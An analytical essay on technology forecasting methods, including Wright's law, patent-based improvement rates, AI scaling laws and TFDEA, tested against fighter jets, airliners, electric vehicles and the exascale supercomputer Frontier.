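
A trend line treats progress as something that happens with time. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed instead that costs depend on experience, which he measured by cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. Wright's law is

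cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

so every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. If w is 0.32, each doubling makes the product 20% cheaper, whether it takes one year or ten.

Nagy and colleagues compared this with the generalized form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and with four other formulas. They had 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies. For every possible cut-off date, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with what came later.

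Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate, and the difference in how fast their errors grew was borderline statistically significant. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. The choice of technology mattered roughly ten times as much as the choice of formula. A formula proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the statistical comparison.

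The two laws perform similarly because production has usually grown exponentially too. If production grows at an annual rate g and cost falls at an annual rate m, eliminating time from the two equations gives Wright's law with exponent w = m/g. Devendra Sahal pointed this out decades earlier, and Nagy and colleagues measured exponents close to m/g in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the errors of the two laws nearly always had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that a forecast is accurate.

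Forecasters therefore can't tell from past data whether time or production drives progress, but the answer matters if production growth is about to change. Suppose a government doubles its orders for a new kind of chip. Wright's law predicts that the cost will fall sooner, while Moore's law predicts no effect. To get a date from Wright's law, the forecaster also has to predict production. Nagy and colleagues' tests left out that source of error, because Wright's law forecasts the cost at a given level of production, not in a given year.

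All of these results concern only the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. Unit cost is a good measure for a kilowatt-hour, which stays the same, but a less good one for televisions, which have improved greatly while their price changed. Nagy and colleagues chose it because it allowed them to compare very different technologies.

### Rates from patent networks

Many technologies lack a long record of cost or performance to which a trend line can be fitted. Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee estimated improvement rates from US patents instead. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, they sorted 97% of the US patent system into 1,757 technology domains. A domain contains inventions that serve the same function using the same branch of science, so batteries and flywheels are in separate domains even though both store energy.

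Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, describe how to estimate a technology's yearly rate of improvement from patents. The idea is that technologies building on central inventions improve faster. A patent is central if many chains of citations run through it. For each patent in a domain, they measure the centrality of the patents it cites and compare it with the value in 1,000 randomized versions of the citation network. They then rank the result against other patents filed in the same year, so that older patents don't score higher just because of their age. They average the ranks across the domain and convert that average to a yearly rate using 30 technologies for which they have both patents and performance measurements.

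For these 30 technologies, they drew log-linear trends through record-breaking products only, so the measured rates describe a frontier with one attribute. The table converts their slopes into yearly factors for five computing and communications technologies:

| Technology | Measure | Measured rate | Patent-based rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | Transistors per chip | 1.44 | 1.55 |
| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 1.54 | 1.57 |
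| Magnetic storage | Bits per unit of volume | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| Optical data transmission | Bandwidth × distance per dollar | 1.92 | 1.45 |
| Electronic computation | Calculations per second | 1.39 | 2.77 |

Patents give a good estimate of the rate of improvement for chips but a very poor one for computation. A tenfold increase in calculations per second takes seven years at the measured rate but would take 2.3 years at the patent-based rate. The measured rates also have problems, since some come from only five or six data points.

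Across all 1,757 domains, the estimates range from 2% a year, for hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 216%, for systems that exchange information over several channels. More than 80% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year. MIT News gives the rate for integrated chips as 42% in its text and 36.5% in a caption. The first is probably a yearly percentage and the second a slope on a logarithmic scale, since a slope of 0.365 compounds to 44% a year. The difference matters far more for the fastest domains, where 216% growth means a factor of 3.2 a year but a slope of 2.16 means a factor of 8.7.

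These very high estimates are also the hardest to check. The domains estimated to improve faster than integrated chips mostly involve software and algorithms, and Singh says researchers have rarely measured performance in these areas over long periods. None of the 30 measured technologies was a kind of software, and the fastest, optical data transmission, had a slope of 0.65. The top estimates therefore assume that the link between centrality and progress holds for software and far above the measured range.

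A patent-based rate is also constant, so it can't show when progress speeds up. Triulzi and Magee measured a rate of 1.34 for genome sequencing from 1970 to 2004, compared with a patent-based rate of 1.13. In Farmer and Lafond's data, which start in 2001, sequencing per dollar improved by a factor of about 2.3 a year. A forecaster relying on the earlier trend or the patents would not have anticipated this structural break.

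To turn even an accurate rate into a date, a forecaster also needs a performance measure, its current best value and a target. Many of the 1,757 domains have no agreed measure. The method is therefore more useful for comparing technologies than for predicting when a particular product will arrive.

### Scaling laws

AI developers can measure one input, training compute, unusually well. A common form of scaling law is

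L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

where L is the model's loss and C its training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and the other constants, A and a, determine how quickly extra compute removes the rest. Developers estimate all three from training runs of different sizes. Apart from E, this is the same equation as Wright's law, with compute in place of cumulative production: each doubling of compute removes the same percentage of the remaining avoidable loss.

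Setting L to a target loss and solving for C gives the compute required:

C required = (A / (target loss − E))^(1/a)

To turn this into a date, the forecaster needs to know how fast the compute of the largest training runs will grow. Training methods also improve, so that developers can reach the same loss with less compute. This is called algorithmic efficiency, and the formula can't predict it because the constants describe one fixed way of training. If compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor h, then

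date = today + ln(C required / C today) / ln(g × h)

For example, suppose today's best model has a loss of 2.5, E is 1.5, a is 0.15, and a developer wants to reach a loss of 2.0. The avoidable part of the loss has to fall from 1.0 to 0.5, which takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold and efficiency doubles each year, the developer gets there in 2.2 years. If compute only doubles each year while efficiency still doubles, it takes 3.3 years, although the scaling law hasn't changed. A forecaster who expects fourfold growth in compute but forgets about algorithmic efficiency would also predict 3.3 years.

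The estimate of E also matters. E lies beyond the range of the data because no developer has unlimited compute. If E were 1.6 instead of 1.5, with the same current loss and exponent, reaching a loss of 2.0 would take more than 220 times today's compute.

Sahal's argument applies here too. As long as compute and efficiency grow at constant rates, the avoidable loss falls by a constant percentage each year, about 27% in the example with fourfold growth. A trend line fitted to that loss would therefore give the same forecast without any compute figures. The scaling law becomes more useful when a forecaster expects either growth rate to change, for instance because chips or money are running short.

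### TFDEA with a single output

In the special case of one attribute, TFDEA is itself a kind of trend extrapolation. Suppose every product has an input of 1 and one output, such as speed. The best mix then contains only the fastest product, because averaging it with anything slower would reduce the output. Call the fastest product's speed V and its release year T. A past product with speed v, released in year t, has a current score of V/v and an effective date of T, so its rate of change is

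rate = (V/v)^(1/(T − t))

This is the average yearly growth from the past product to the current best. The products that count towards the average are simply the past records, and the date formula becomes

date = T + ln(target/V) / ln(average rate)

Take four successive records: 100 in 2020, 150 in 2021, 400 in 2023 and 800 in 2024. The three that a later product has surpassed give these rates:

| Past record | Improvement to 800 | Years | Rate of change |
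|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (2020) | 8 times | 4 | 1.68 |
| 150 (2021) | 5.33 times | 3 | 1.75 |
| 400 (2023) | 2 times | 1 | 2.00 |

The average rate of improvement is a factor of 1.81 per year. A product with a speed of 3,200 would be four times as fast as the current best. Reaching that speed at this rate takes 2.3 years, so the TFDEA forecast for the product is about 2026.3.

Log-linear regression on the same four records gives a rate of 1.67 and a date of about 2026.9. The lower rate accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap between the forecasts. The rest comes from the regression line's lower starting point in 2024, which is 736 rather than 800. The random walk starts from 800 and uses the average growth from the first record to the last, 1.68 a year, which gives 2026.7.

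TFDEA produces the earliest date because it counts the last jump more heavily. The doubling from 400 to 800 is part of all three rates in the table, and it is the whole of the rate for the 2023 record. The growth from 100 to 150 is part of only one rate, where it is spread over four years. Working in logarithms, each method's estimate is approximately a weighted average of the growth in the three periods, with these weights:

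| Period | Yearly growth | TFDEA | Regression | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | 1.50 | 8% | 20% | 25% |
| 2021–2023 | 1.63 | 39% | 60% | 50% |
| 2023–2024 | 2.00 | 53% | 20% | 25% |

More than half of the TFDEA rate comes from a single year. This helps if progress has sped up, since regression would take longer to pick up the change, but it makes the forecast less accurate if the last record was a fluke or a misreported specification. If the 2024 record had been 600 instead of 800, the TFDEA date would move by a year and a half, to 2027.8, and the regression date by nine months, to 2027.6.

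A period without new records can also make forecasts wrong. Suppose it is now 2027 and nothing has beaten 800. TFDEA with effective dates still gives a rate of 1.81 and a date of 2026.3, which has already passed. The static version, which counts all years to and from the cut-off, gives a rate of 1.29 and a date of 2032.5. The random walk gives 2031.7 if the forecaster enters the three years without a record as years of zero growth. A regression on the four records alone has the same problem as the effective-date version, so anyone fitting a line to records should check how old the latest one is.

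Only the random walk has a formula for how far off these forecasts might be. If 2022 counts as a year of no change, the volatility K is 0.42. The central forecast for 2026 is then about 2,260, with a one-standard-deviation range from about 1,100 to 4,700. The true range is wider because K is estimated from only four changes. The formula is also only a rough guide here, because records can't fall, whereas costs in a random walk can. Still, the target of 3,200 is well inside the range for 2026, and TFDEA and regression differ by only half a year, which is small compared with the uncertainty that both leave out.

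With only one attribute, TFDEA adds little to a trend line drawn through the records and weighted toward recent growth. The table lists its assumptions alongside those of the other methods.

| Method | Data needed | Shape of progress | Treatment of noise | Attributes | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear regression | Past values of one measure | Constant percentage a year | Temporary deviations from the line | One | Error bars, often too narrow |
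| Random walk with drift | Yearly values of one measure | Constant percentage a year on average | Lasting shocks that add up | One | Full range of outcomes with probabilities |
| Wright's law | Past costs and production, and a forecast of production | Constant percentage per doubling of cumulative production | Temporary deviations from the curve | One | Error bars for cost at a given production, not for the date |
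| Patent-based rate | Patents and citations, and measured rates for other technologies | Constant percentage a year | Averages over many patents | One general rate, with no specified measure | Only from the misses on the 30 measured technologies |
| Scaling law | Training runs of different sizes, and forecasts of compute and algorithmic efficiency | Constant percentage of avoidable loss per doubling of compute | Deviations from the fitted curve | One, loss or a score | Error bars for loss at a given compute, not for the date |
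| TFDEA | Specifications and release dates of many products | Constant percentage a year, the same for every output | None, since it takes every specification as exact | Several | None |

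## Hold-out tests of frontier methods on older technologies

In a hold-out test, the forecaster fits each method to data up to a past date and checks its forecasts against the products that came later. The TFDEA test with the fullest published results uses American fighter jets. Inman and colleagues imagined an analyst in 1960 who knows the specifications of seven jets that the United States will need over the next 22 years and wants to predict when each will first fly.

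### Fighter jets

The rival method was a regression that Joseph Martino published in 1993. Like Alexander and Nelson's engine equation, it predicts a date from an aircraft's characteristics. Martino had data on 17 characteristics, but too few aircraft to use them all, and many of the characteristics rose together. Martino narrowed them to four using expertise and stepwise regression, which adds or drops variables according to how much they improve the fit. Inman and colleagues later used the same four as outputs in TFDEA.

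Inman, Anderson and Harmon ran the test twice. Their 2005 paper, *Improving Time to Market Forecasts*, used an early version of TFDEA that counted years from 1959, while the 2006 article used effective dates. In 2014, Lim and colleagues repeated the calculation with both rules for choosing between equally good mixes.

| Jet | First flight | Regression | TFDEA, 2005 version | TFDEA, earliest effective dates (as in 2006) | TFDEA, latest effective dates |
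|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F4E | 1967 | 1959.3 | 1961 | 1964.0 | 1964.0 |
| F14 | 1971 | 1962.6 | 1968 | 1977.0 | 1980.0 |
| F5E | 1971 | 1976.3 | 1979 | 1978.0 | 1980.0 |
| F15 | 1972 | 1967.6 | 1972 | 1974.0 | 1974.0 |
| F16 | 1974 | 1967.8 | 1973 | 1971.8 | 1971.8 |
| F18 | 1978 | 1971.8 | 1973 | 1976.4 | 1976.4 |
| F20 | 1982 | 1975.1 | 1974 | 1977.8 | 1977.8 |
| Average error in years | | 6.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

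All three versions of TFDEA beat the regression on average, but individual forecasts vary a lot. With effective dates, TFDEA puts the F15 two years too late and the F4E three years too early. It puts the F14 six or nine years too late, depending on the rule, whereas the 2005 version put it three years too early. The regression does even worse on the F4E, dating it to early 1959, before the imaginary analyst made the forecast.

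With only seven jets, an advantage of this size could be luck. In 2005, Inman and colleagues put the probability of such a large gap arising by chance at 7%. With the revised method it fell to 0.85%, although the 2006 article still gives the old figure. The lower figure depends on the rule for effective dates, because the same statistical test gives 7% again when applied to the forecasts with the latest dates.

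Inman and colleagues reply that the results are compelling because the seven jets are the full population, not a sample. They also point out that the task was hard, since it meant using 16 years of data to forecast the next 23. The first argument works for describing these seven aircraft. But for someone deciding whether to use TFDEA on another technology, the jets are closer to a single case, because all seven forecasts use the same 6.9% rate of change and will all be wrong if that rate is.

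The rate comes from six older jets. Leaving out any one of them gives an average error between 3.7 and 4.5 years, so the result doesn't depend on any single aircraft. But leaving out the two that improved fastest, the F94 and the F100, raises the average error to almost 11 years, far worse than the regression's.

The analyst in the scenario knows that the seven jets will arrive over the next 22 years. An even simpler forecast would be to guess the middle of that period, 1971, for all of them. The average error would be 3.7 years, the same as TFDEA's best result. TFDEA did not use the 22-year limit, so it did extract some information about the pace of progress from the older jets, but a planner who already had a rough idea of the period would have gained little from it.

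### Why the regression did badly

TFDEA did better because it got the overall pace about right. With the earliest effective dates, its forecasts were on average 0.6 years too late, while the regression's were 4.9 years too early. The regression was better at ordering the jets. Apart from the F5E, whose short range neither method took into account, it put them all in the right order but dated each one four to eight years too early. TFDEA wrongly put the F16 before the F15 and the F14 after the F18.

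The regression's dates in this test were mostly too early, which is the opposite of the error expected from following the average product. The average product reaches a given level of performance later than the best one does, so a regression should date leading products too late. By the scores that Lim and colleagues calculated, all 12 jets from before 1960 were also state of the art when they first flew, so restricting the regression to state-of-the-art jets would have changed nothing.

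The form of the equation is a more likely cause. Martino's regression adds a fixed number of years for each unit of performance, such as 5.4 years for each additional Mach number. Going from Mach 1 to Mach 2 therefore takes as long as going from Mach 2 to Mach 3, although the first step doubles the speed and the second raises it by only 50%. TFDEA works with percentage improvements, as Alexander and Nelson's equation did by taking logarithms. A regression on the logarithms of the four attributes would have been a fairer comparison.

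The published regression also contains a mistake. Inman and colleagues state that they fitted it to 19 jets from before 1960, but the later recalculation lists 19 jets in total, only 12 of them from before 1960. The equation explains 94.3% of the variation in dates with a standard error of 3.18 years, which implies that the dates have a standard deviation of 11.8 years. Nineteen dates between 1944 and 1959 could have a standard deviation of at most 7.7 years. The dates of all 19 jets up to 1982 have a standard deviation of 11.8 years, so the printed equation must include the seven jets it was supposed to forecast.

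The regression forecasts probably came from an equation other than the printed one, because their squared errors add up to 302, while those of the printed equation add up to only 141 across all 19 jets. If Inman and colleagues produced the forecasts by fitting the regression to the 12 older jets, the comparison was a hold-out test. But they then estimated five coefficients from only 12 aircraft, so the poor result is weak evidence of how regression would perform with more data.

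### Hindsight in the choice of attributes

Inman and colleagues excluded Martino's scoring model to keep later knowledge out of the test, since the model relies on weights set by experts. Martino had found it about as accurate as the regression.

The four attributes still reflect hindsight, because Martino chose them using data that included the later jets. This helped both methods, and probably the regression more, since stepwise regression selects the attributes that make a regression fit well. Both errors are therefore likely to be lower than those of a real forecaster in 1960, who would also have had to guess which attributes would matter 20 years later.

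Choosing the variables can take up much of a study. *Forecasting MBT Technologies Using DEA and LR* applies TFDEA and multiple linear regression to main battle tanks from 1941 to 1994, but first compares several statistical methods for selecting the variables. If the selection uses data from the whole period, it can favor attributes that a forecaster working partway through that period would have had no reason to prefer.

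Inman and colleagues suggest that TFDEA could reduce the problem by including more attributes. Regression has trouble separating the effects of attributes that rise together, but DEA does not, so TFDEA could have included flight range and might have dated the F5E better. With only 12 older jets, however, few attributes can be added. Each one gives every jet another way to be the best at something, so more jets stay on the frontier, where they contribute no rate of change. Inman and colleagues acknowledge that DEA needs many products for each attribute and propose weight restrictions as a remedy.

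### Airliners

The 2014 recalculation also covers commercial airliners. Lim and colleagues forecast four later aircraft from 24 that entered service up to 2007, using five attributes: range, passenger capacity, fuel efficiency per passenger, maximum speed and cruising speed.

| Airliner | Release date in the study | Earliest effective dates | Latest effective dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 787-8 | 2010 | 2008.0 | 2008.4 |
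| 747-8 | 2011 | 2013.6 | 2014.7 |
| 787-9 | 2013 | 2022.4 | 2024.3 |
| A350-900 | 2013 | 2019.9 | 2021.7 |
| Average error in years | | 5.2 | 6.3 |

All four airliners arrived within six years of the cut-off, so an average error of five or six years is very large. Predicting that all four would appear immediately, in 2007, would have given an average error of 4.75 years.

In terms of performance, the same airliner forecasts are off by only about 1% on average, because airliners were improving so slowly. For the fighter jets, an error of 3.7 years corresponds to a difference in performance of about 28%. The airliner forecasts would therefore be useful for judging whether a design is ambitious, but not for predicting when it will enter service. Since airlines order new aircraft years in advance, manufacturers' own schedules would be a more natural benchmark here than a regression.

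### Databases, wireless networks and batteries

To measure progress in database systems, Anderson, Hollingsworth and Inman estimated a yearly rate of change in *Assessing the rate of change in the enterprise database system market* (2001). They used benchmark results published by the Transaction Processing Performance Council, an industry body, and proposed using the rate to forecast future leaders in the benchmark. Inman later extended the study and concluded that TFDEA described the state of the art more accurately than basic regression.

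That conclusion is almost true by definition, because the frontier consists of the best systems. Describing existing systems is also a much easier test than predicting the next one.

Lim, Anderson and Kim (2012) ran a proper hold-out test in *Forecast of Wireless Communication Technology*. They fitted TFDEA and a regression to technologies from 1979 to 2001, then forecast those that appeared between 2001 and 2011, including fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. They treated TFDEA as measuring best practice and regression as measuring average practice, and suggested that forecasters choose between them according to their purpose. A phone company deciding when to replace its network might want to know when the best equipment will reach a certain speed, while a regulator might care more about what a typical network will offer.

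If the goal is to forecast the best product, a trend line through the record-setting products would be a stronger benchmark than a regression on all products. TFDEA can beat that regression simply because it is fitted to better products, which would not show that its linear programming adds anything. TFDEA would have to beat a line through the fastest network at each date, or through the best value of some simple index, to show that the linear programming helps.

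According to Lim and colleagues, B. F. Cole's 2009 dissertation at the Georgia Institute of Technology used batteries to compare TFDEA with two other methods. One was a hyperplane, similar to the flat surface that Dodson fitted to missile propulsion systems, and the other was a growth model that tracks several attributes together. Cole found that TFDEA's errors were less biased and closer to a normal distribution than those of the other two.

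Low bias is useful, particularly for someone who makes many forecasts and wants the errors to cancel out, but it does not guarantee that any one forecast will be close. For example, TFDEA was almost unbiased on the jets because it dated three of them two to seven years too late and the other four between one and a half and just over four years too early.

### Electric vehicles

Timothy Anderson, who helped to develop TFDEA, is a co-author of the jet, airliner, database and wireless studies. His involvement doesn't make the studies wrong, and he and his colleagues have published several of the method's faults, including its dependence on software and its inability to score some designs. But developers know which settings tend to work and have more reason to keep adjusting a method that performs badly, so tests by outsiders are especially valuable. The most detailed outside test was unfavourable.

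In *Technology forecasting of electric vehicles using data envelopment analysis*, Tudorie (2012) built three models at Delft University of Technology for SKF, a car industry supplier that wanted a practical forecasting tool. One model covered battery electric vehicles, one covered hybrids and one covered both. Performance meant acceleration and driving range for battery vehicles, and fuel economy, carbon dioxide emissions and acceleration for hybrids. Each model forecast yearly performance up to 2020, and Tudorie checked the forecasts against existing vehicles.

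For the first 11 or 12 periods in the data, every vehicle was state of the art. Because none had been surpassed, there was no rate of change to calculate, and it was hard to tell whether progress had been steady. Tudorie blamed the combination of many attributes and few vehicles released over a short time, and recommended at least three times as many products as attributes. The fighter-jet test only just meets that standard, with 12 older jets and four attributes.

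The models also consistently underestimated the attributes that governments regulate. New regulation can change the pace of progress, which a constant rate does not allow for. General Motors' EV1, a battery car built for California's 1990 zero-emission rules, is an example. According to the account Tudorie quotes, its range grew from 96 km per charge in 1996 to 161 km in 1999, and soon afterwards to 257 km with a different type of battery. Carmakers then won weaker rules in court, and in 2002 General Motors withdrew the cars and crushed most of them. The best available range fell, but a frontier built from release dates cannot show a decline.

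The method also could not anticipate plug-in hybrids and extended-range vehicles, which combine existing parts in new ways. Tudorie concluded that TFDEA was unsuitable for electric vehicles and would work best for mature technologies with steady progress and no outside pressure. It might also suit some emerging technologies, if a few attributes describe them well and governments do not regulate their performance.

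The developers, Lim and colleagues, describe this thesis only briefly. They mention that the forecasts for battery vehicles were more accurate than those for hybrids, but not that Tudorie rejected the method for both. Segmented rates address part of the criticism because they let battery vehicles and hybrids improve at different speeds within one model. They do not help with new regulation or with a type of vehicle that has no past products.

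### Segmented rates on six datasets

The broadest test is also by the developers, Lim and Anderson. They compared segmented rates with ordinary TFDEA on six datasets from earlier studies, using a rolling forecast origin. They repeated the forecast from a series of cut-off dates, each time using only the products released by then. For example, a forecaster might use data up to 2000 to forecast later products, then add the products from 2001 and forecast again.

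Repeating the forecast from several dates is a better design than the single cut-off in the jet test, because it shows whether a method works only from a lucky starting point. If the jet analyst had worked in 1955 or 1965, different aircraft would have determined the rate of change, and TFDEA might have done much better or worse. Using existing datasets also left less room to choose products and attributes that favoured the new version.

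Segmented rates gave more accurate forecasts than a single rate, but the evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. With a rolling origin, the same late product can be forecast many times, and forecasts from neighbouring dates use nearly the same data. The number of technologies, six, is a better guide to the sample size.

Average errors can also leave out the hardest cases. Ordinary TFDEA cannot date a design that has no score, which happens when a product goes beyond earlier ones in a way the model cannot handle. *Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility* addresses this problem. If TFDEA's average error excludes such designs, it omits cases that a trend line's average would include, since a trend line would give them a date, possibly a bad one.

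This test compared using several rates of change with ordinary TFDEA, which is itself a frontier method. The result therefore supports using several rates once a forecaster has chosen a frontier method, but it does not settle whether to choose one. A direct test would be to fit a trend line to only the record-setters in each product family and forecast from the same cut-off dates.

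## Forecasts of computing hardware compared with what happened

Forecasts published in advance avoid a problem with hold-out tests, which are run by people who already know which attributes turned out to matter. The dates of several such forecasts for computing hardware have now passed. The main one that used TFDEA concerns the exascale supercomputer, which performs a billion billion operations a second, or one exaflop. A petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop, and a teraflop is a millionth.

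### Forecasts from trends and from engineering

The usual measure of supercomputer speed is TOP500, which ranks the 500 fastest machines twice a year by their performance on LINPACK, a benchmark that involves solving a large set of linear equations. Leading machines reached a teraflop in 1997 and a petaflop in 2008, according to *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013) by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. That thousandfold improvement took 11 years, and at the same pace machines would reach an exaflop in 2019.

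insideHPC's *Exascale by 2018* (2012) got almost the same date from the previous thousandfold step, from a gigaflop to a teraflop. That step had also taken 11 years, a rate of about 1.875, which puts exascale in mid-2019. Official plans were slightly more ambitious. Participants in a December 2009 workshop, whose results appear in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*, were looking for ways to build such a machine by 2018.

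These dates did not account for electricity use. In 2007 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, to lead a study of whether an exascale machine was feasible by 2015. The machine was supposed to draw no more than 20 megawatts. *Frontier* (2023), a paper on the architecture of the supercomputer of that name, explains the limit. A supercomputer cost about $100 million and lasted about five years, which came to about $20 million a year. A megawatt of power cost about $1 million a year, so above 20 megawatts the electricity would cost more than the machine.

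The study's designs were projected to need 68 to 155 megawatts, far more than the 20-megawatt target. Moving data was a bigger problem than arithmetic. *The Tops in Flops* (Kogge, 2011) projected that the energy for one operation would fall from 70 picojoules to between 5 and 10 over the next decade. But with a conventional architecture, fetching and storing the numbers would bring the total to at least 1,000 picojoules in 2015, while an exascale machine running on 20 megawatts could use only 20 picojoules per operation. Kogge concluded that a practical exascale machine was out of reach by 2015 and might not be possible "anytime in the foreseeable future".

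Two months later, the lecture slides *Hardware Evolution Trends of Extreme Scale Computing* (Kogge, 2011) did give a date for exascale, "at best 2020ish", if technology continued to evolve as before. Such a system would have limited memory and draw more than 20 megawatts.

Other experts were sceptical of the trend line too. Horst Simon, an editor of the TOP500 list, bet Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, that no exascale machine would exist by 2019. Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future* reports that Lippert was confident enough to double the stakes to €2,000. In January 2013, The Register's *Power-mad HPC fans told* summarised an interview with Simon and Jack Dongarra, another TOP500 editor, as predicting no exascale machine for at least eight years. A few months later, JASON thought that a 20-megawatt machine with a peak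 speed of one exaflop was likely within six to ten years, but that it would have too little memory for many of the government's applications.

### The TFDEA forecast

Lim, Anderson and Shott (2014), in *Technological Forecasting of Supercomputer Development*, treated exascale as a target that required speed, much better energy efficiency and far more operations running in parallel. They compared multicore systems, which use powerful general-purpose processors; manycore systems, which use large numbers of simple, low-power cores; and hybrid systems, which combine ordinary processors with accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs).

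Either a hybrid or a manycore system was forecast to reach exascale between early 2021 and late 2022. This was up to four years later than the existing performance curve implied, because power efficiency still had to improve by a factor of 23 and was improving too slowly to get there by 2020, the official target.

An exaflop at 20 megawatts is 50 gigaflops per watt, so a 23-fold gap puts the starting point at about 2.2 gigaflops per watt. If we count from the beginning of 2013, efficiency has to grow by 37% to 47% a year to close the gap within the forecast window.

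TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) announced on 30 May 2022 that Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first exascale machine on the list. The full list, TOP500's *June 2022* (2022), gives Frontier a speed of 1.102 exaflops, a power draw of 21.1 megawatts and an efficiency of 52.23 gigaflops per watt. That is about 19 megawatts per exaflop, just within the limit set 14 years earlier. Efficiency had grown by about 40% a year from the same starting point.

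| Forecast | Made in | Date for exascale | Compared with May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Energy workshop (a target) | December 2009 | 2018 | About four years too early |
| Kogge | April 2011 | 2020 at best | Two years after the earliest date |
| insideHPC | February 2012 | Mid-2019 | Three years too early |
| Simon and Dongarra, in The Register | January 2013 | 2021 or later | Correct |
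| JASON | April 2013 | 2019 to 2023 | Correct |
| Lim and colleagues | October 2014 | Early 2021 to late 2022 | Correct |

The TFDEA forecast was the most precise of the correct forecasts, but it was also the last to be made. JASON, Simon and Dongarra had already predicted the timing correctly without a frontier model. These forecasters all considered power, so the result is stronger evidence for including the right attribute than for data envelopment analysis in particular.

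### Why the performance curve was too early

Supercomputers had been getting faster partly by using more electricity. In 2011, Kogge wrote that a modern one usually drew 4 to 6 megawatts. Raising that to 20 megawatts allows a one-time fourfold increase in speed, after which speed can grow only as fast as efficiency. The speed record grew by a factor of about 1.65 a year from the first petaflop machine in June 2008 to Frontier, compared with 1.875 over the earlier decades. This thousandfold increase took 14 years instead of 11.

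Fugaku, the Japanese machine that Frontier displaced from first place, shows how much the two attributes can differ. It has no GPUs and reached 442 petaflops at 29.9 megawatts. Scaled up to an exaflop, it would draw about 68 megawatts, almost exactly what Kogge's group had projected for its most efficient design. A buyer willing to pay for that much power might have had an exascale machine well before 2022.

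A trend line through performance alone could still have given a good date, depending on its starting point. Kogge and Resnick (2013), in *Yearly Update*, found that the average speed of the ten fastest machines had grown by about 1.8 times a year. At that rate, the record of late 2010, 2.57 petaflops, would grow to an exaflop around the beginning of 2021, while the much higher record of June 2013, about 33.9 petaflops, would get there in early 2019. A forecaster looking only at performance would probably have preferred the 2019 date because it uses newer data, though the power limit is a reason to distrust it.

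Simon won the bet, as the fastest machine on the November 2019 list ran at less than 150 petaflops. But part of Simon's reasoning was wrong. In TOP500's *"No Exascale for You!" An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon*, Simon called the recent rise in power efficiency a one-time gain from switching to accelerators and simple cores. Efficiency then improved more than twentyfold, mostly through better accelerators. Simon had also expected all ten of the fastest machines to use accelerators by 2015, but Fugaku, which had none, led the list until 2022.

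### The wrong processors

Lim and colleagues' forecast was less accurate about the details of the machine. Its two leading candidates were a hybrid system built by Cray with Intel processors and an IBM Blue Gene system with PowerPC processors. Frontier is a hybrid like the first candidate, and its builder was Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which bought Cray in 2019 and calls the system the HPE Cray EX. But AMD made both its processors and its GPUs, so the forecast was wrong about the chips.

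The Blue Gene candidate was doubtful from the start. Simon had said in May 2013, well over a year before the paper came out, that the current Blue Gene was the last of the line. TFDEA could not account for this because it uses the specifications of existing products, not their makers' plans. A planner choosing a supplier would have needed to check those plans separately.

The 2008 study by Kogge's group had an even larger gap in its list of designs. It covered systems with powerful processors, systems with simple ones and a design from scratch, but not hybrids of processors and GPUs, which Kogge was still adding in 2011. The study made two projections of energy use for the designs it covered. The optimistic one assumed that the power of each memory chip and of the network would stay constant as processors got faster, and the pessimistic one assumed that both would rise in step with processor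 speed. Kogge and Resnick found that the energy per operation of actual systems from 2008 to 2012 fell between the two projections. The engineering model was therefore accurate over four years, even though it left out the hybrid design that eventually succeeded.

Frontier also needed less of a breakthrough than the study had suggested. Al Geist, chief technology officer of the American exascale project, told OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that runs the machine, that getting there took "very incremental steps". Frontier's predecessors Titan and Summit had already combined CPUs with GPUs. TFDEA requires this kind of continuity, but it was not obvious in advance. Doug Kothe, the project's director, said that when Titan appeared in 2012, not everyone in the field expected its design to become the basis for exascale.

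### How much one correct date shows

The forecast window was almost two years wide. If someone in 2014 had thought exascale was equally likely to arrive at any time from 2018 to the end of 2025, a window of that width would have had about a 22% chance of containing the date. One success at those odds is encouraging, but it can't establish how reliable the method is.

Government budgets also affected the date. According to OLCF, private companies were unlikely to pay for such a machine, so its supporters first had to persuade federal agencies and Congress. Several early alliances of national laboratories failed. In 2012 the Department of Energy began paying chip makers and system builders to work on power consumption and other problems, and set up joint purchasing for three laboratories. In 2013 Simon complained that Congress was not providing enough money. The main software project started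 in 2016, and in 2018 the department announced up to $1.8 billion for exascale hardware.

Technology probably determined when a 20-megawatt machine first became possible, while funding determined how soon after that somebody built one. Research funding also helped improve the technology. If Congress had paid for the hardware two years later, Frontier would probably have missed the forecast window, although the chips might have been ready on time. TFDEA has no variable for funding, so it works only to the extent that future funding resembles the funding behind the past rate of change.

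China may have reached exascale first. In October 2021, *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*, in the trade publication The Next Platform, reported from an anonymous source that two Chinese machines had passed an exaflop on LINPACK that March. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* gives their sustained speed as 1.05 exaflops and notes that China did not submit them to TOP500.

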